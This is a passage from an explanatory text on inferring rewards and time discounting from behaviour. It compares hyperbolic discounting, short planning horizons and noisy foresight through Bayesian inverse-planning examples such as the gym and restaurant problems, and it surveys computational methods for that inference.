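With n = 0, the agent sees only the fee. With n = 1, it also sees the effort of exercising, but not the benefits, so it expects that it would go home after buying and waste the fee. With n = 2, it sees the whole plan, which is worth −1 − 16 + 30 = 13, and carries it out.

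The agent with n = 1 would exercise if it became a member, because the benefits would then be one step away. The naive hyperbolic discounter made the opposite mistake, since it expected to exercise and then didn't. An observer who sees an agent go home at the start can't tell whether it has a short horizon, hates exercise or is a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter. If someone gives the agent a membership and it exercises, a one-step horizon explains both choices, whereas the other two kinds of agent would go home again.

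The value of −1 for buying assumes that the agent is naive, meaning that it expects its later self to ignore everything beyond today's window. If an agent with n = 1 correctly foresaw that it would exercise, buying would be worth −1 − 16 = −17, because it would count the effort but not the benefits. It would refuse the membership even if it were free. Foresight saved the sophisticated hyperbolic discounter a wasted fee, but it gives this agent a stronger reason to reject a plan with a total reward of 13.

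Whether such an agent makes sense depends on what the horizon represents. If the agent foresees the benefits but doesn't care about anything two steps away, it can predict that it will exercise and dislike the prospect. If the horizon is a limit on how far the agent can think, it can't make that prediction, because it would have to foresee benefits that lie beyond its horizon. The same discount function describes both agents, but the naive version suits the one that can't think further ahead.

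### Which way the agent changes its mind

The gym problem shows a difference that also appears in simple choices between a smaller reward and a larger one that comes a step later. A hyperbolic discounter is most patient about distant choices, because one more step of delay then hardly changes a reward's weight. An agent with a short horizon is instead most patient about choices close at hand. The extra step doesn't change the later reward's weight when both rewards fall inside the planning window, but it reduces that weight to zero when only the earlier reward does.

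The two agents therefore change their minds in opposite directions. The table returns to the choice between $100 and $110 a day later.

| Days until the first payment | Hyperbolic discounter (k = 1) | Undiscounted agent with n = 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $110 | No preference |
| 9 | No preference | No preference |
| 7 | $100 | $100 |
| 6 or fewer | $100 | $110 |

The agent with the short horizon has no preference until the first payment falls within its horizon. At that point it would commit to the $100. A day later, both payments are within its horizon and it prefers the $110.

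An observer who sees no reversal learns much less. If the larger reward comes more than n steps after the smaller one, the agent with the short horizon never considers both rewards together before it must decide. It takes the smaller reward and looks like a very impatient discounter. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 always waits one more step for a reward more than twice as large, so it shows no reversal in that case. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports simulations of hyperbolic agents with several values of k. Only the agent with k = 1.8 acted inconsistently, putting off the delayed reward for ever.

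A short horizon can produce endless delay too. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) notes that a constant horizon leads to very bad behaviour in some environments. Suppose an agent can collect a reward once, and the reward grows with each step of waiting from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on, always staying below 1. An agent with n = 1 always sees a larger reward one step away, so at every step it plans to wait once more and then collect, and it never collects anything. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 waits twice and takes the 3/4. Endless postponement therefore doesn't prove hyperbolic discounting. It points to hyperbolic discounting if the agent keeps giving up a larger later reward for something immediate, and to a short horizon if the agent keeps passing over a reward it could take now for a larger one that has just entered its horizon.

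The observer also has to follow the same two dated rewards over time. The 2017 simulations included an agent whose effective horizon grew as it got older. At first it was too short-sighted to wait for a delayed reward, and later it waited every time. Its actions were time-consistent, even though they resemble the switch in the table, because it had become more patient about new choices without changing its mind about an old one. *Smoking Today and Stopping Tomorrow* (Jehiel and Lilico, 2010) gives a similar explanation of smoking, in which people may smoke when young because their foresight is short and refrain when older because it has improved. This account fits Fred poorly, since he already sees the harm and has repeatedly planned to quit.

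### Patient agents that seem to discount

The direction of the reversal identifies a short horizon only if foresight ends abruptly. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) studies agents whose foresight fades gradually. These agents are perfectly patient, in that they want the largest undiscounted total, but they don't know how good a future reward will be.

To judge a reward t steps away, the agent imagines it and arrives at a figure s, which equals the true value u plus random noise. The figure is right on average, but the variance of the noise grows in proportion to t, because distant events are harder to imagine. The agent also knows how good events of this kind usually are. It represents this knowledge as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Bayes' rule combines the two into a best estimate:

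estimate = μ + D(t) × (s − μ), with D(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

Here k is the noise variance that each step adds, divided by σ² (Gabaix and Laibson write α for this ratio). The further away the event is, the less the agent trusts its imagination and the closer its estimate stays to the usual value μ. If μ is zero, the average estimate of a reward u is u/(1 + kt), the same value a hyperbolic discounter would calculate. With k = 0.1, the agent estimates a reward of 3 that is ten steps away at 1.5 on average, although it doesn't discount.

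Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Swerving now has a utility of −2, and hitting the hole will have a utility of −4. Most potholes are minor, so the driver's prior for the utility of hitting one has mean −1 and variance 1. Her view is poor, so the noise has variance 9. D is therefore 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, and her average estimate of the utility of hitting the hole is −1 + 0.1 × (−4 + 1) = −1.3. This is better than −2, so she stays on course and hits the hole. She does so because she underestimates the damage, even though she doesn't discount it for being in the future.

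Agents of this kind reverse their preferences in the same direction as hyperbolic discounters. Most choose the larger, later reward when both are far away, and most choose the smaller one when it is close, provided the later reward is not too much larger. But they do not want to commit in advance, because they expect to know more when the time comes and think a commitment would only stop them from using better information. They therefore behave outwardly like naive hyperbolic discounters.

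Gabaix and Laibson prove that the resemblance can mislead a researcher. They imagine a "confused social scientist" who fits a model with true discounting to these agents' choices. The scientist recovers the curve 1/(1 + kt) and, up to the choice of zero point and unit, the correct reward function. The fitted model predicts the choice probabilities exactly, but its explanation for them is wrong. An observer doing inverse planning would make the same mistake if impatience were the only explanation for k in the model.

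The abrupt horizon is an extreme case of the same model, in which μ is zero and the noise is zero up to step n and infinite afterwards. D(t) is then 1 up to step n and 0 beyond it. The direction of a reversal therefore depends on how foresight declines with distance. If the noise variance grows at a steady or slowing rate, the agent looks more patient about distant choices, as a hyperbolic discounter does. An abrupt limit produces the opposite reversal. The agent would imitate exponential discounting only if the variance grew exponentially, which Gabaix and Laibson call a "heroic" assumption.

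Some choices could still distinguish noisy foresight from discounting. If μ is not zero, the estimate moves towards μ rather than zero as the event gets further away. For example, if μ = 1 and k = 0.1, a reward of 0.5 looks on average like 0.75 from ten steps away, so it seems better the later it comes. An unpleasant event worth −1 looks neutral from ten steps away and attractive from further off. A declining discount function can't make a bad event attractive, only less important. Someone who happily accepts an engagement next year that she would refuse for tomorrow, with no other benefit attached, may therefore be imagining it inaccurately. However, Gabaix and Laibson expect μ to be close to zero in many cases, partly because good and bad events are both common. In those cases, this evidence disappears.

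### Tests that separate the causes

An observer who can vary the circumstances has more to go on than the direction of the reversal.

| Test | Hyperbolic discounting | Abrupt horizon of n steps | Noisy foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of reversal as the rewards approach | From larger to smaller | From smaller to larger | From larger to smaller |
| Pays to restrict its later choices | Yes if sophisticated, no if naive | No, if it can't see past n | No |
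| Effect of experience or more time to think | May reveal its own habits to it, but k stays the same | More patience, if n grows | More patience |

Demand for commitment is useful evidence mainly when it is present. A person who pays to remove a later option, as Strotz did with his salary, expects to be tempted. People who don't pay may be naive, or they may lack foresight rather than self-control. Most people seem not to pay. Gabaix and Laibson report that experiments usually find only a weak taste for commitment and little or no willingness to pay for it. Few businesses sell commitment for its own sake, apart from personal trainers and apps that block distracting websites. Mortgages force people to save, but people take them out to buy homes, so they are poor evidence of a wish for commitment.

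Changing how well people can think about the future tests the foresight explanation more directly. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Imas, Kuhn and Mironova in which people divided a tiresome task between the present and a later date. Those who had an hour to consider the division chose more patiently. The hour might have improved their forecasts or, on a self-control explanation, weakened temptation. Two further results fit better with improved forecasting than with a general weakening of temptation. The extra time had little effect on decisions about other matters, and within the group that had to wait, people who were better at processing information were relatively more patient.

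Blanchard and Hayden, also cited by Gabaix and Laibson, found that monkeys making an abstract choice on a computer acted as if they discounted rewards by 10 per cent per second, but hardly discounted at all in a foraging task with the same timing. A fixed k can't explain the difference, but a better understanding of the foraging task can. People's measured discount rates also correlate only weakly between different areas of life. An observer who infers k from someone's diet should therefore hesitate to use it to predict that person's savings.

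The evidence on experience is less clear. Gabaix and Laibson cite a study in which people procrastinated less once they had experience of a task, but the students in Wiegand's survey mostly became less patient over twelve weeks of similar choices. Those choices probably taught them little about what the prize would be worth to them, so the result is only weak evidence against noisy foresight. Work by Anujit Chakraborty and Chad Kendall, summarised in the University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* (2026), is a bigger problem for the test. They found that people systematically fail to take their own future choices into account, even after repeated experience. An agent that becomes more patient with practice probably had trouble foreseeing the future, but a lack of improvement doesn't rule it out.

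Another way to distinguish the two is to tell the agent what lies ahead. Learning about the benefits of exercise gives an agent with n = 1 a reason to buy the membership, provided it takes them into account, but doesn't change a hyperbolic discounter's choice, because the discounter has already counted them. Gabaix and Laibson cite a study by Liebman and Luttmer, who explained to older workers how delaying retirement would raise their Social Security payments. A year later, early retirement was four percentage points lower. This suggests that at least some of these workers had not already considered the later payments and rejected them as too distant.

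The cause also affects which self's ranking an observer should respect. Gabaix and Laibson argue that discounting caused by poor foresight is not evidence of what is good for the agent, because it would disappear if the agent were fully informed. In that case a helper should supply the missing information, and restricting the agent's choices could do harm. They also expect poor foresight to occur together with true discounting and present bias, so a person who takes the smaller reward may need both information and a commitment.

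## The joint inference, step by step

A choice to pass up the larger reward has several possible explanations, and more than one may be true. To compare them with Bayes' rule, an observer first has to turn each one into a complete description of an agent.

### Describing an agent

Evans and colleagues describe an agent by five components:

θ = (p(s), R, Y, k, α)

The first, p(s), is the agent's belief, which gives a probability to each state the world might be in. Bob may be 90 per cent sure that the noodle shop is open when it is closed. R is the reward function. Y is the agent's type, which can be consistent (it doesn't discount), naive or sophisticated. The last two are k, the steepness of discounting, and α, the softmax parameter.

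When the agent makes an observation o, it updates its belief by Bayes' rule, p(s | o) ∝ p(s) × p(o | s), and then averages the value of each action over the states it still thinks possible. The observer has to keep track of these updates, because Bob's walk towards a closed noodle shop makes sense only until he can see the door. The agents in the gym problem know everything relevant, so the calculations below don't include their beliefs.

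None of the five components limits how far ahead the agent plans. To include short-sighted agents, the observer has to add the planning horizon n, which is an extension of the 2016 model:

θ = (p(s), R, Y, k, n, α)

The value formula then also assigns zero value to anything the agent imagines at a delay greater than n. The type now matters even when k = 0, because a moving planning window also makes an agent time-inconsistent.

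### Likelihood, prior and enumeration

As before, the likelihood is the product of the softmax probabilities of the observed actions, but it now depends on the whole of θ:

P(a₀, …, a_T | θ) = P(a₀ | s₀, θ) × … × P(a_T | s_T, θ)

Every factor uses delay 0 because the agent was choosing at that moment. Its forecasts of later choices affect the factors only through the action values. The observer never sees the naive agent's plan to exercise, but without that plan the agent would have been less likely to buy the membership.

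Evans and colleagues use independent uniform priors on bounded intervals, so within those bounds the posterior is proportional to the likelihood. A uniform prior still builds in an assumption about how patient the agent is. Suppose k is uniform between 0 and 4. The weight on a reward one step away, 1/(1 + k), then lies between 0.2 and 1, but half of the prior probability falls on weights below 1/3. An observer who instead made the weight uniform over the same range would start out expecting more patient agents.

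Evans and colleagues replace each continuous parameter with a grid of values and go through every combination. For each one, the computer

1. solves the agent's planning problem, which gives the value of every action in every state;
2. turns the values into probabilities with the softmax rule;
3. multiplies together the probabilities of the actions the observer saw;
4. multiplies the result by the prior.

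The observer divides each of these products by their sum to get the posterior. This method, called *enumeration*, is exact for the grid, although the grid itself is an approximation. The observer finds the probability of a single statement, such as "the agent is naive", by adding up the posterior over all combinations in which it is true.

### Two functions that call each other

Evans and colleagues wrote their model in the language WebPPL as a *probabilistic program*, a program that can make random choices and calculate the probabilities of its own results. The program's core consists of two short functions.

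The function *agent* takes a state and a delay and returns a probability for each action. It picks an action at random, finds its expected value, and weights that pick by exp(α × value). Collecting the weighted picks gives the softmax distribution.

The function *expUtility* takes a state, an action and a delay and returns the action's value. If the episode is over, the value is zero. Otherwise it is the reward, discounted for the delay, plus the average value of what follows. That average depends on what the agent will do next, so the function calls *agent*.

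In the gym problem, *agent* starts in the first state with delay 0 and calls *expUtility* for buying the membership, which records the fee and calls *agent* for the second state with delay 1. *agent* then calls *expUtility* for exercising, which halves the effort to −8 and moves on to the benefits, with delay 2. The episode then ends, and each call returns its value to the one before it, back to the first choice.

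This program describes a naive agent, because each forecast of a later choice uses the delay measured from today. Changing the delay to 0 in the forecasting call makes the agent sophisticated. Making *expUtility* return zero whenever the delay exceeds n gives the agent a planning horizon.

The observer's inference is a second program that calls this one. It draws an agent from the prior, runs it, and weights the draw by how probable the observed actions were for that agent. The online tutorial *social cognition* explains that WebPPL suits this kind of problem because its inference operator is an ordinary function, so one inference can contain another, as when an observer reasons about someone who is also reasoning.

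The two functions would repeat a lot of work if run exactly as written. Four possible moves at each of ten steps give 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences to follow. Many of these pass through the same square after the same number of steps, and the value from there on doesn't depend on how the agent arrived. *Dynamic programming* calculates each such value once and stores it, so a map of 40 squares requires at most 40 × 10 × 4 = 1,600 values.

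### Four agents at the gym

The gym problem has rewards of −1 for the membership, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefits, and is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the observer knows that α = 1 and considers four agents equally likely.

| Agent | Type | k | Horizon n | Reward for the benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | Naive | 1 | Whole problem | 30 |
| S | Sophisticated | 1 | Whole problem | 30 |
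| M | Naive | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| L | Consistent | 0 | Whole problem | 10 |

N and S are hyperbolic discounters, and M is myopic. L has low benefits from exercise and no bias. For L, exercising is worth −16 + 10 = −6, so it would go home even if it were a member, and it would gain nothing from paying the membership fee.

The values for N and S follow Skalse and Abate, whose agents plan as if their later choices will be free of noise. M's values use the same convention. Going home is always worth 0, so the probability of choosing the other action, with value v, is 1/(1 + exp(−v)).

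| Agent | Value of buying | Probability of buying | Value of exercising, once a member | Probability of exercising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 1 | 0.731 | −1 | 0.269 |
| S | −1 | 0.269 | −1 | 0.269 |
| M | −1 | 0.269 | 14 | 0.999999 |
| L | −1 | 0.269 | −6 | 0.002 |

Suppose the observer sees the agent go home at once. The likelihood for each agent is one minus its probability of buying.

| Agent | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
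|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.25 | 0.269 | 0.067 | 0.11 |
| S | 0.25 | 0.731 | 0.183 | 0.30 |
| M | 0.25 | 0.731 | 0.183 | 0.30 |
| L | 0.25 | 0.731 | 0.183 | 0.30 |

The products add up to 0.616, and dividing each by this sum gives the last column. The observer has learned only that the agent is probably not naive about its discounting. S, M and L are exactly tied because buying has a value of −1 under all three.

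The difference still matters to someone who wants to help, because S needs a contract and M needs information. L is right to go home, since the full plan would give it a total reward of −7.

Suppose the agent buys the membership and then goes home. The likelihood is the probability of buying times the probability of not exercising. The priors are equal, so they cancel.

| Agent | Buys | Then goes home | Likelihood | Posterior |
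|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.534 | 0.53 |
| S | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| M | 0.269 | 0.0000008 | 0.0000002 | near 0 |
| L | 0.269 | 0.998 | 0.268 | 0.27 |

The naive agent typically buys the membership and then gives up, yet its posterior after this behaviour is only a little above one half. With α = 1, mistakes that lose 1 unit of utility are common, so S or L could easily have bought the membership by accident. L is more probable than S because it almost never exercises as a member, while S does about a quarter of the time. M is practically ruled out because it would have exercised.

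The tie among S, M and L depends on what the agents expect of their later choices. In the 2016 model, agents expect those choices to be noisy too. S therefore assigns probability 0.27 to exercising by accident if it becomes a member. At the start, S values that exercise at 2, so the value of buying rises from −1 to about −0.46. If the agent goes home at once, S gets a posterior of 0.26, M and L get about 0.31 each, and N gets 0.13. The tie is no longer exact, but the observer still learns very little from one visit about which of the three the agent is.

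### When the noise is unknown too

In practice the observer doesn't know α. Suppose it is either 1 or 5, with equal probability, so there are eight possible agents instead of four. The table shows each agent's likelihood of buying and then going home.

| Agent | α = 1 | α = 5 | Posterior, both values together |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.534 | 0.987 | 0.76 |
| S | 0.197 | 0.007 | 0.10 |
| M | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |
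| L | 0.268 | 0.007 | 0.14 |

The two columns of likelihoods have almost the same sum, so the posterior probability of each value of α is still about one half. But the observer's belief about α now depends on the agent's type. If the agent is naive, it is probably careful, with a 65 per cent chance that α = 5. If it is sophisticated, it is almost certainly careless, with a 97 per cent chance that α = 1, because a careful sophisticated agent would hardly ever have bought the membership.

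Estimating the noise first and the type afterwards would lose this connection, so the observer infers all the parameters jointly. The connection also helps the observer interpret later evidence. If the same agent turned out to be careful in other choices, the observer could conclude that it was probably naive at the gym.

### A free membership

If the agent makes the same first choice, to go home, on ten separate occasions, N becomes very improbable, but S, M and L remain equally probable. They differ only in what they would do as members, so to tell them apart the observer has to see the agent choose after joining.

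Suppose the agent that first went home is given a membership and now exercises. We use the earlier posterior as the new prior and multiply each entry by the probability of exercising under that entry.

| Agent | After going home at once | Probability of exercising | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.109 | 0.269 | 0.029 | 0.07 |
| S | 0.297 | 0.269 | 0.080 | 0.20 |
| M | 0.297 | 0.999999 | 0.297 | 0.73 |
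| L | 0.297 | 0.002 | 0.001 | under 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.407, which is also the probability the observer should have given this outcome before offering the membership. A short horizon is now the most probable explanation. S still has a fifth of the probability because an agent of that type would exercise by mistake fairly often.

If the agent goes home again instead, M's probability falls to about zero, and the posterior is 0.50 for L, 0.37 for S and 0.13 for N. L and S are hard to tell apart because both usually go home. They differ only in how often they lapse, and each further refusal multiplies the odds of L over S by about 1.36. After ten refused memberships, the odds are about 22 to 1. The gift can never separate N from S because they behave identically once they are members, so the observer has to use the first choice to distinguish them.

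An observer who can't hand out memberships may still get the same evidence by waiting. S, M and L each buy a membership by mistake in about 27 per cent of episodes when α = 1, and what they do next is as informative as the test. When α = 5, they choose more carefully and make this mistake only about once in 150 episodes, so they rarely reach the states where their behaviour would reveal how they differ.

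The test assumes that the agent hasn't changed between the two choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on inferring rewards from imperfect people, including the 2016 paper, assumes that the person's policy stays fixed. But someone who went home in January and exercises in March may have discovered that exercise does her more good than she thought. The test also assumes that a free membership has the same effect as one the agent bought. A person who feels obliged to use a gift, or who would have exercised only to get her money's worth, doesn't fit the three-state model.

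### How the prior decides a tie

When agents are equally likely to produce the observed behaviour, their relative probabilities stay as they were in the prior. Suppose the observer thinks low benefits are three times as common as each of the other explanations, so L has a prior of 1/2 and S, M and N have 1/6 each. After the agent goes home at once, L has a posterior of 0.56, S and M have 0.19 each, and N has 0.07. The observer might report that the agent probably gets little out of exercise, although that explanation fits the behaviour no better than a short horizon or sophisticated discounting does.

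The free membership largely overcomes this difference. If the agent exercises, the posterior for M is 0.73, the same as before to two decimal places, and the posterior for L falls to about 0.005.

A prior can also favour an explanation without anyone intending it. Suppose the observer gives equal weight to every agent on the list but includes three versions of L, with benefits worth 5, 10 and 15. All three value buying at −1. Once the agent goes home, low benefits again have a total posterior of 0.56, only because they have more entries on the list. With a uniform prior over a grid, an explanation that fits over a wide range of parameter values gets the same advantage. That is reasonable if the range reflects how common such agents are, but often it reflects only where someone chose to end the grid.

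As a member, the version of L with benefits worth 15 values exercising at −16 + 15 = −1, the same as S does. Both agents therefore choose each action with the same probability in both states, so observing their behaviour in this problem cannot distinguish them, with or without free memberships. The observer's relative probability for the two agents always stays at its prior value.

To tell S from the patient agent with benefits of 15, the observer would have to change the problem. Suppose the agent can go home or sign a contract that commits it to buying the membership and exercising. At the start, S values the contract at 1 and signs with probability 0.73. The patient agent values it at −1 − 16 + 15 = −2 and signs with probability 0.12. Such pairs of agents are common, and Skalse and Abate have general results on when they arise.

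### What the calculation costs

The cost of enumeration is the number of candidate agents times the cost of solving the planning problem for each one. Both grow quickly.

If the three restaurant rewards, k and α in a version of Bob's problem each have ten possible values, there are 100,000 possible naive agents and 100,000 sophisticated ones. There are 10,000 consistent agents, because k makes no difference to them. Adding ten possible horizons raises the total from 210,000 to 2.1 million. Every further parameter with ten values multiplies the total by ten.

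*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey that compares economic and machine-learning methods, gives how much computation planning takes. In one sweep, the computer goes through every state, action and possible next state, which takes on the order of |A| × |S|² operations for |A| actions and |S| states. With 4 actions and 100 states, that is 40,000. A discounter of the kind Evans and colleagues model needs a sweep for each step of delay, so a 20-step problem takes 800,000 operations per agent, or about 170 billion for 210,000 agents. If every action leads to one definite state, as when Bob walks along a street, the computer can skip the other possible next states, and the total falls to about 1.7 billion.

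The number of states is the bigger obstacle. If d quantities describe a state and each has N possible values, there are N^d states. If we add Bob's hunger and money to his position, each on a scale of ten, 100 states become 10,000 and a full sweep takes 10,000 times as much computation. Richard Bellman called this the *curse of dimensionality*. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that, for problems with continuous states, no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case. Uncertainty makes this worse, because an agent that doesn't know which of ten shops are open has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible situations to consider on every square.

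The inference has to try only finitely many horizons, because increasing the horizon n beyond the length of the problem makes no difference. For a naive agent that doesn't discount within its window and plans as if its later choices will be exact, a single backward calculation covers all of these horizons, because it finds the best total over n steps from the best total over n − 1 steps, which it has already computed.

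Trying different values of the noise parameter α also takes little computation for agents that expect to make exact choices later. Their action values don't depend on α, so the computer can solve the problem once and then apply the softmax rule for each α. For agents that expect their own noise, as in the 2016 model, it has to solve the problem again for each α.

### Replacing enumeration

When the list of agents is too long to go through, an observer can sample from it. The random walk that goes back to Ramachandran and Amir works for k and α as well as for rewards. Each new candidate still requires solving the planning problem, so sampling helps when there are many parameters but not when there are many states. The walk can also get stuck near one explanation. For example, if it changes one parameter at a time and the combinations in between fit badly, it may take a long time to move from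 a short horizon to steep discounting.

A *particle filter* is convenient when actions arrive one by one. The observer starts by drawing a random sample of agents, called particles, from the prior. After each action, the observer weights every particle by the probability of that action for that agent, then draws a new sample in proportion to the weights. With 1,000 particles and the four gym agents, the sample starts with about 250 copies of each agent. After the observed agent goes home, the sample has about 109 copies of N and about 297 of each of the others. If the observed agent then exercises with the free membership, M has about 730 copies and L about 2.

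If the filter happens to drop those last two copies, it can never return to L, however strong the later evidence for it. People therefore use many more particles or change some at random after each step.

A third approach finds the single set of parameters that makes the observed behaviour most probable, instead of computing a posterior. It repeatedly adjusts the parameters along the *gradient*, the direction in which a small change raises the likelihood fastest. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes the standard version for estimating rewards, which maximises the log-likelihood of the actions under a softmax policy, subject to a *soft Bellman equation*. This equation links the value of an action now to the values of the softmax choices that follow.

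Gradient methods can handle far larger problems than enumeration. Rawat and Rust describe work on Google Maps that fitted a route reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. To their knowledge, it is the largest published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In other large problems, the table of values can be replaced by a neural network trained to make the two sides of the Bellman equation agree at a sample of states. The values can be wrong even when the two sides nearly agree. With a discount factor of 0.99, if every value is too high by 100, the two sides differ by only 1. An error that is the same in every state, however, doesn't change which action is best.

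These methods are harder to apply to the agents considered here. Under exponential discounting, the same equation links the values of neighbouring states at every delay. Skalse and Abate note that naive and sophisticated agents with other discount functions generally have no such equation. Evans and colleagues solve this problem with a delay variable, but this requires a separate set of values for each delay. A gradient can adjust k or a reward in small steps, but an agent is either naive or sophisticated, and n must be a whole number, so the computer has to fit each case separately and compare the results.

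More seriously, a single best estimate hides ties. If the gym agent went home at once, a program could return S, M or L, depending on where its search started, without reporting that the other two fit equally well.

### Recovering a discount function in continuous time

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, use gradients to recover a discount function in continuous time. They reverse the usual IRL setup by assuming that the observer knows the rewards and has to infer the discounting.

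They interpret the weight d(t) as the probability that a reward will still be available at time t. An agent discounts because something may go wrong before then. The risk at each moment is the *hazard rate*, h(t) = −d′(t)/d(t). If the hazard rate is constant, discounting is exponential. If it is constant but the agent doesn't know its size, and the agent's uncertainty follows a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, the weights become

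d(t) = 1/(1 + t/b)^a

With a = 1 and b = 1/k, the discount function is the ordinary hyperbola 1/(1 + kt). After time t without a mishap, the agent's estimate of the hazard rate has fallen to a/(b + t). Schultheis and colleagues prove that an endless stream of positive rewards would have infinite value if a is 1 or less, which rules out the ordinary hyperbola (a = 1) in problems that never end. In their simulations they use a = 3 and a = 5, with b = 1.

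The agent's best policy is found by training a neural network to satisfy the continuous-time version of the Bellman equation at randomly chosen states and times. The inference then uses the moments when the agent switches actions. If the agent switches from spending its income to investing it, the two actions must have had equal value at that moment. For any candidate a and b, the observer can calculate the difference between the two values at each observed switch. The best candidates minimise the sum of the squared differences. A second neural network estimates how the values would change with a and b, which provides the gradient.

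Schultheis and colleagues tested the method on two simulated problems. In one, the agent receives a steady income and decides whether to spend it or put it in a bank account with a varying interest rate. In the other, the agent moves along a line with a small reward on one side and a large, distant reward on the other. The researchers recorded the times at which the agents switched, added random errors to them, and calculated the mismatch and its gradient for a grid of parameter pairs (11 by 11 in the first problem and 15 by 15 in the second). The mismatch was low near the true parameters, and the gradients mostly pointed towards them.

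This gives the basic idea limited support. The data came from agents that followed the model exactly except for timing errors, and Schultheis and colleagues left experiments with people for future work. The method also produces only a best-fitting curve, not a posterior.

Another problem is that the method assumes an agent that keeps to its old plans, like a resolute agent. At time τ, this agent weights a reward at a later time t by d(t)/d(τ), so it continues to discount from the original starting point. In the gym problem with d(t) = 1/(1 + t), it buys the membership and then values exercising at −16 + 30 × (1/3)/(1/2) = 4, so it exercises. Schultheis and colleagues describe the simulated investor's change from spending to investing as a preference reversal, but the change is part of its best plan from the beginning. The method as it stands could not explain someone who buys a membership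 and then stays at home.

In *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, Cao, Wu and Xu (2024) try to infer both rewards and discounting. They apply their method to an automated investment adviser that learns a client's preferences from past decisions. The client's discount weights may follow almost any pattern over time, including extra weight on the years when a child goes to college. Cao and colleagues treat the current weight as part of the state, which turns the client's decision back into an ordinary planning problem. They give conditions under which the client's complete policy determines both the rewards and the discounting.

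Their algorithm is narrower than their theory, covering only exponential discounting in a problem with discrete steps and noisy choices. It searches for the parameters with the highest likelihood. They prove that the likelihood has a single smooth peak near the true parameters, so a gradient search will reach it quickly if it starts close enough, but this guarantee doesn't extend to searches that start far away. They tested the algorithm on two simulated investment problems.

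Observing several people is another way to get more information. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a group of experts share one reward function but discount at different, unknown exponential rates. For example, some intensive care teams take patients off ventilators sooner than other teams do, perhaps because they give more weight to immediate changes in the patient's condition. In this paper, "planning horizon" means the discount factor γ, not a number of steps n.

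For any given set of discount factors, Yao and colleagues can find the best reward function by linear programming, a fast standard technique. Choosing the discount factors is harder, because a grid with 100 values per expert requires a million such calculations for three experts and a hundred million for four. Instead of a grid, they use *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to decide which discount factors to try next. They also had to stop the method from giving the same discount factor to several experts who behaved differently, which its most obvious version sometimes did.

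## The restaurant experiments

Evans and colleagues tested their joint inference on a problem that people can also solve by common sense. An observer watches someone walk to lunch and infers what the walker likes, what she believes and whether temptation changed her mind. The researchers then asked people to explain the same walks and compared their explanations with the model's inferences.

### Two walks to lunch

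The streets and restaurants are the ones from Bob's problem, except that the salad bar is now a vegetarian cafe. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* gives a version of the map with coordinates, in which the nearer donut branch is four steps from the start, the farther one is five, and the cafe is seven. The direct route to the cafe runs north and passes right beside the farther donut branch three steps before the cafe. A nine-step route avoids this spot by turning east after two steps, passing the noodle shop and reaching the cafe from the other side.

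The first walk goes north as if to the cafe and then turns into the farther donut branch. The second takes the long way round and ends at the cafe. Both are inefficient whatever the walker prefers, because someone who wanted a donut could have gone to the nearer branch, and someone who wanted the cafe could have saved two steps. Hyperbolic discounting explains the first walk if the agent is naive and the second if the agent is sophisticated.

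### Why the donut is tempting

Evans and colleagues give each restaurant two rewards, an *immediate* one that the walker receives on arrival and a *delayed* one that the walker receives one step later. The book describes the first as how good the food tastes and the second as how good the person feels after eating it.

For example, suppose a donut gives a utility of 10 on arrival and −8 a step later, while the cafe gives nothing on arrival and 10 a step later. The totals are 2 for a donut and 10 for the cafe. The table shows what these meals are worth to a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, ignoring the cost of walking.

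| Where the walker is | Nearer donut branch | Farther donut branch | Cafe, direct way | Cafe, long way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.67 | 0.52 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| Beside the farther branch | – | 2.33 | 2.00 | – |

From a distance, the pleasure of the donut and the discomfort after it have similar weights, so they largely cancel. One step from the door, the pleasure has weight 1/2 and the discomfort only 1/3. The naive walker sets out for the cafe because 1.11 is the largest value in the first row, but then changes her mind beside the donut shop.

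The sophisticated walker knows that if she goes the direct way, she will end up with a donut worth 0.52 to her now. The nearer donut is worth 0.67 and the cafe by the long way is worth 0.91, so she takes the long way. If it were blocked, she would go to the nearer donut branch. Evans and colleagues point out that a sophisticated walker who likes the cafe enough can still take the direct way, because she correctly predicts that she will resist the donut.

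Explaining the detour when k = 1 requires the second reward. With a single positive reward for each restaurant, the cafe would have to be worth more than twice as much as the donut to justify walking nine steps instead of four. But then the donut would not tempt her even from one step away, and she would have no reason to avoid it.

### What the observer can infer from one walk

In the first of the paper's three examples, the observer knows that the walker has accurate beliefs and that the two donut branches are equally good. The observer infers from a walk that ends in a donut that the walker is either naive or very noisy. If she is naive, she must like the cafe more than donuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts. With the donut rewards above and k = 1, the cafe's delayed reward must be between 6 and about 11.7.

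This walk is stronger evidence of naivety when the penalty for a wasted step is larger. If the penalty is as small as in Bob's original problem, the observer could attribute the walk to ordinary carelessness about which donut branch is nearer.

The detour to the cafe links the walker's tastes to her discounting. Evans and colleagues report that a low value for the cafe fits this walk badly at any k, because she would simply have gone for a donut. A high value fits only together with steep discounting, since otherwise she could have walked past the donut shop safely. Their plot of this relationship covers values of k from 0 to 2. The same donut rewards give these ranges:

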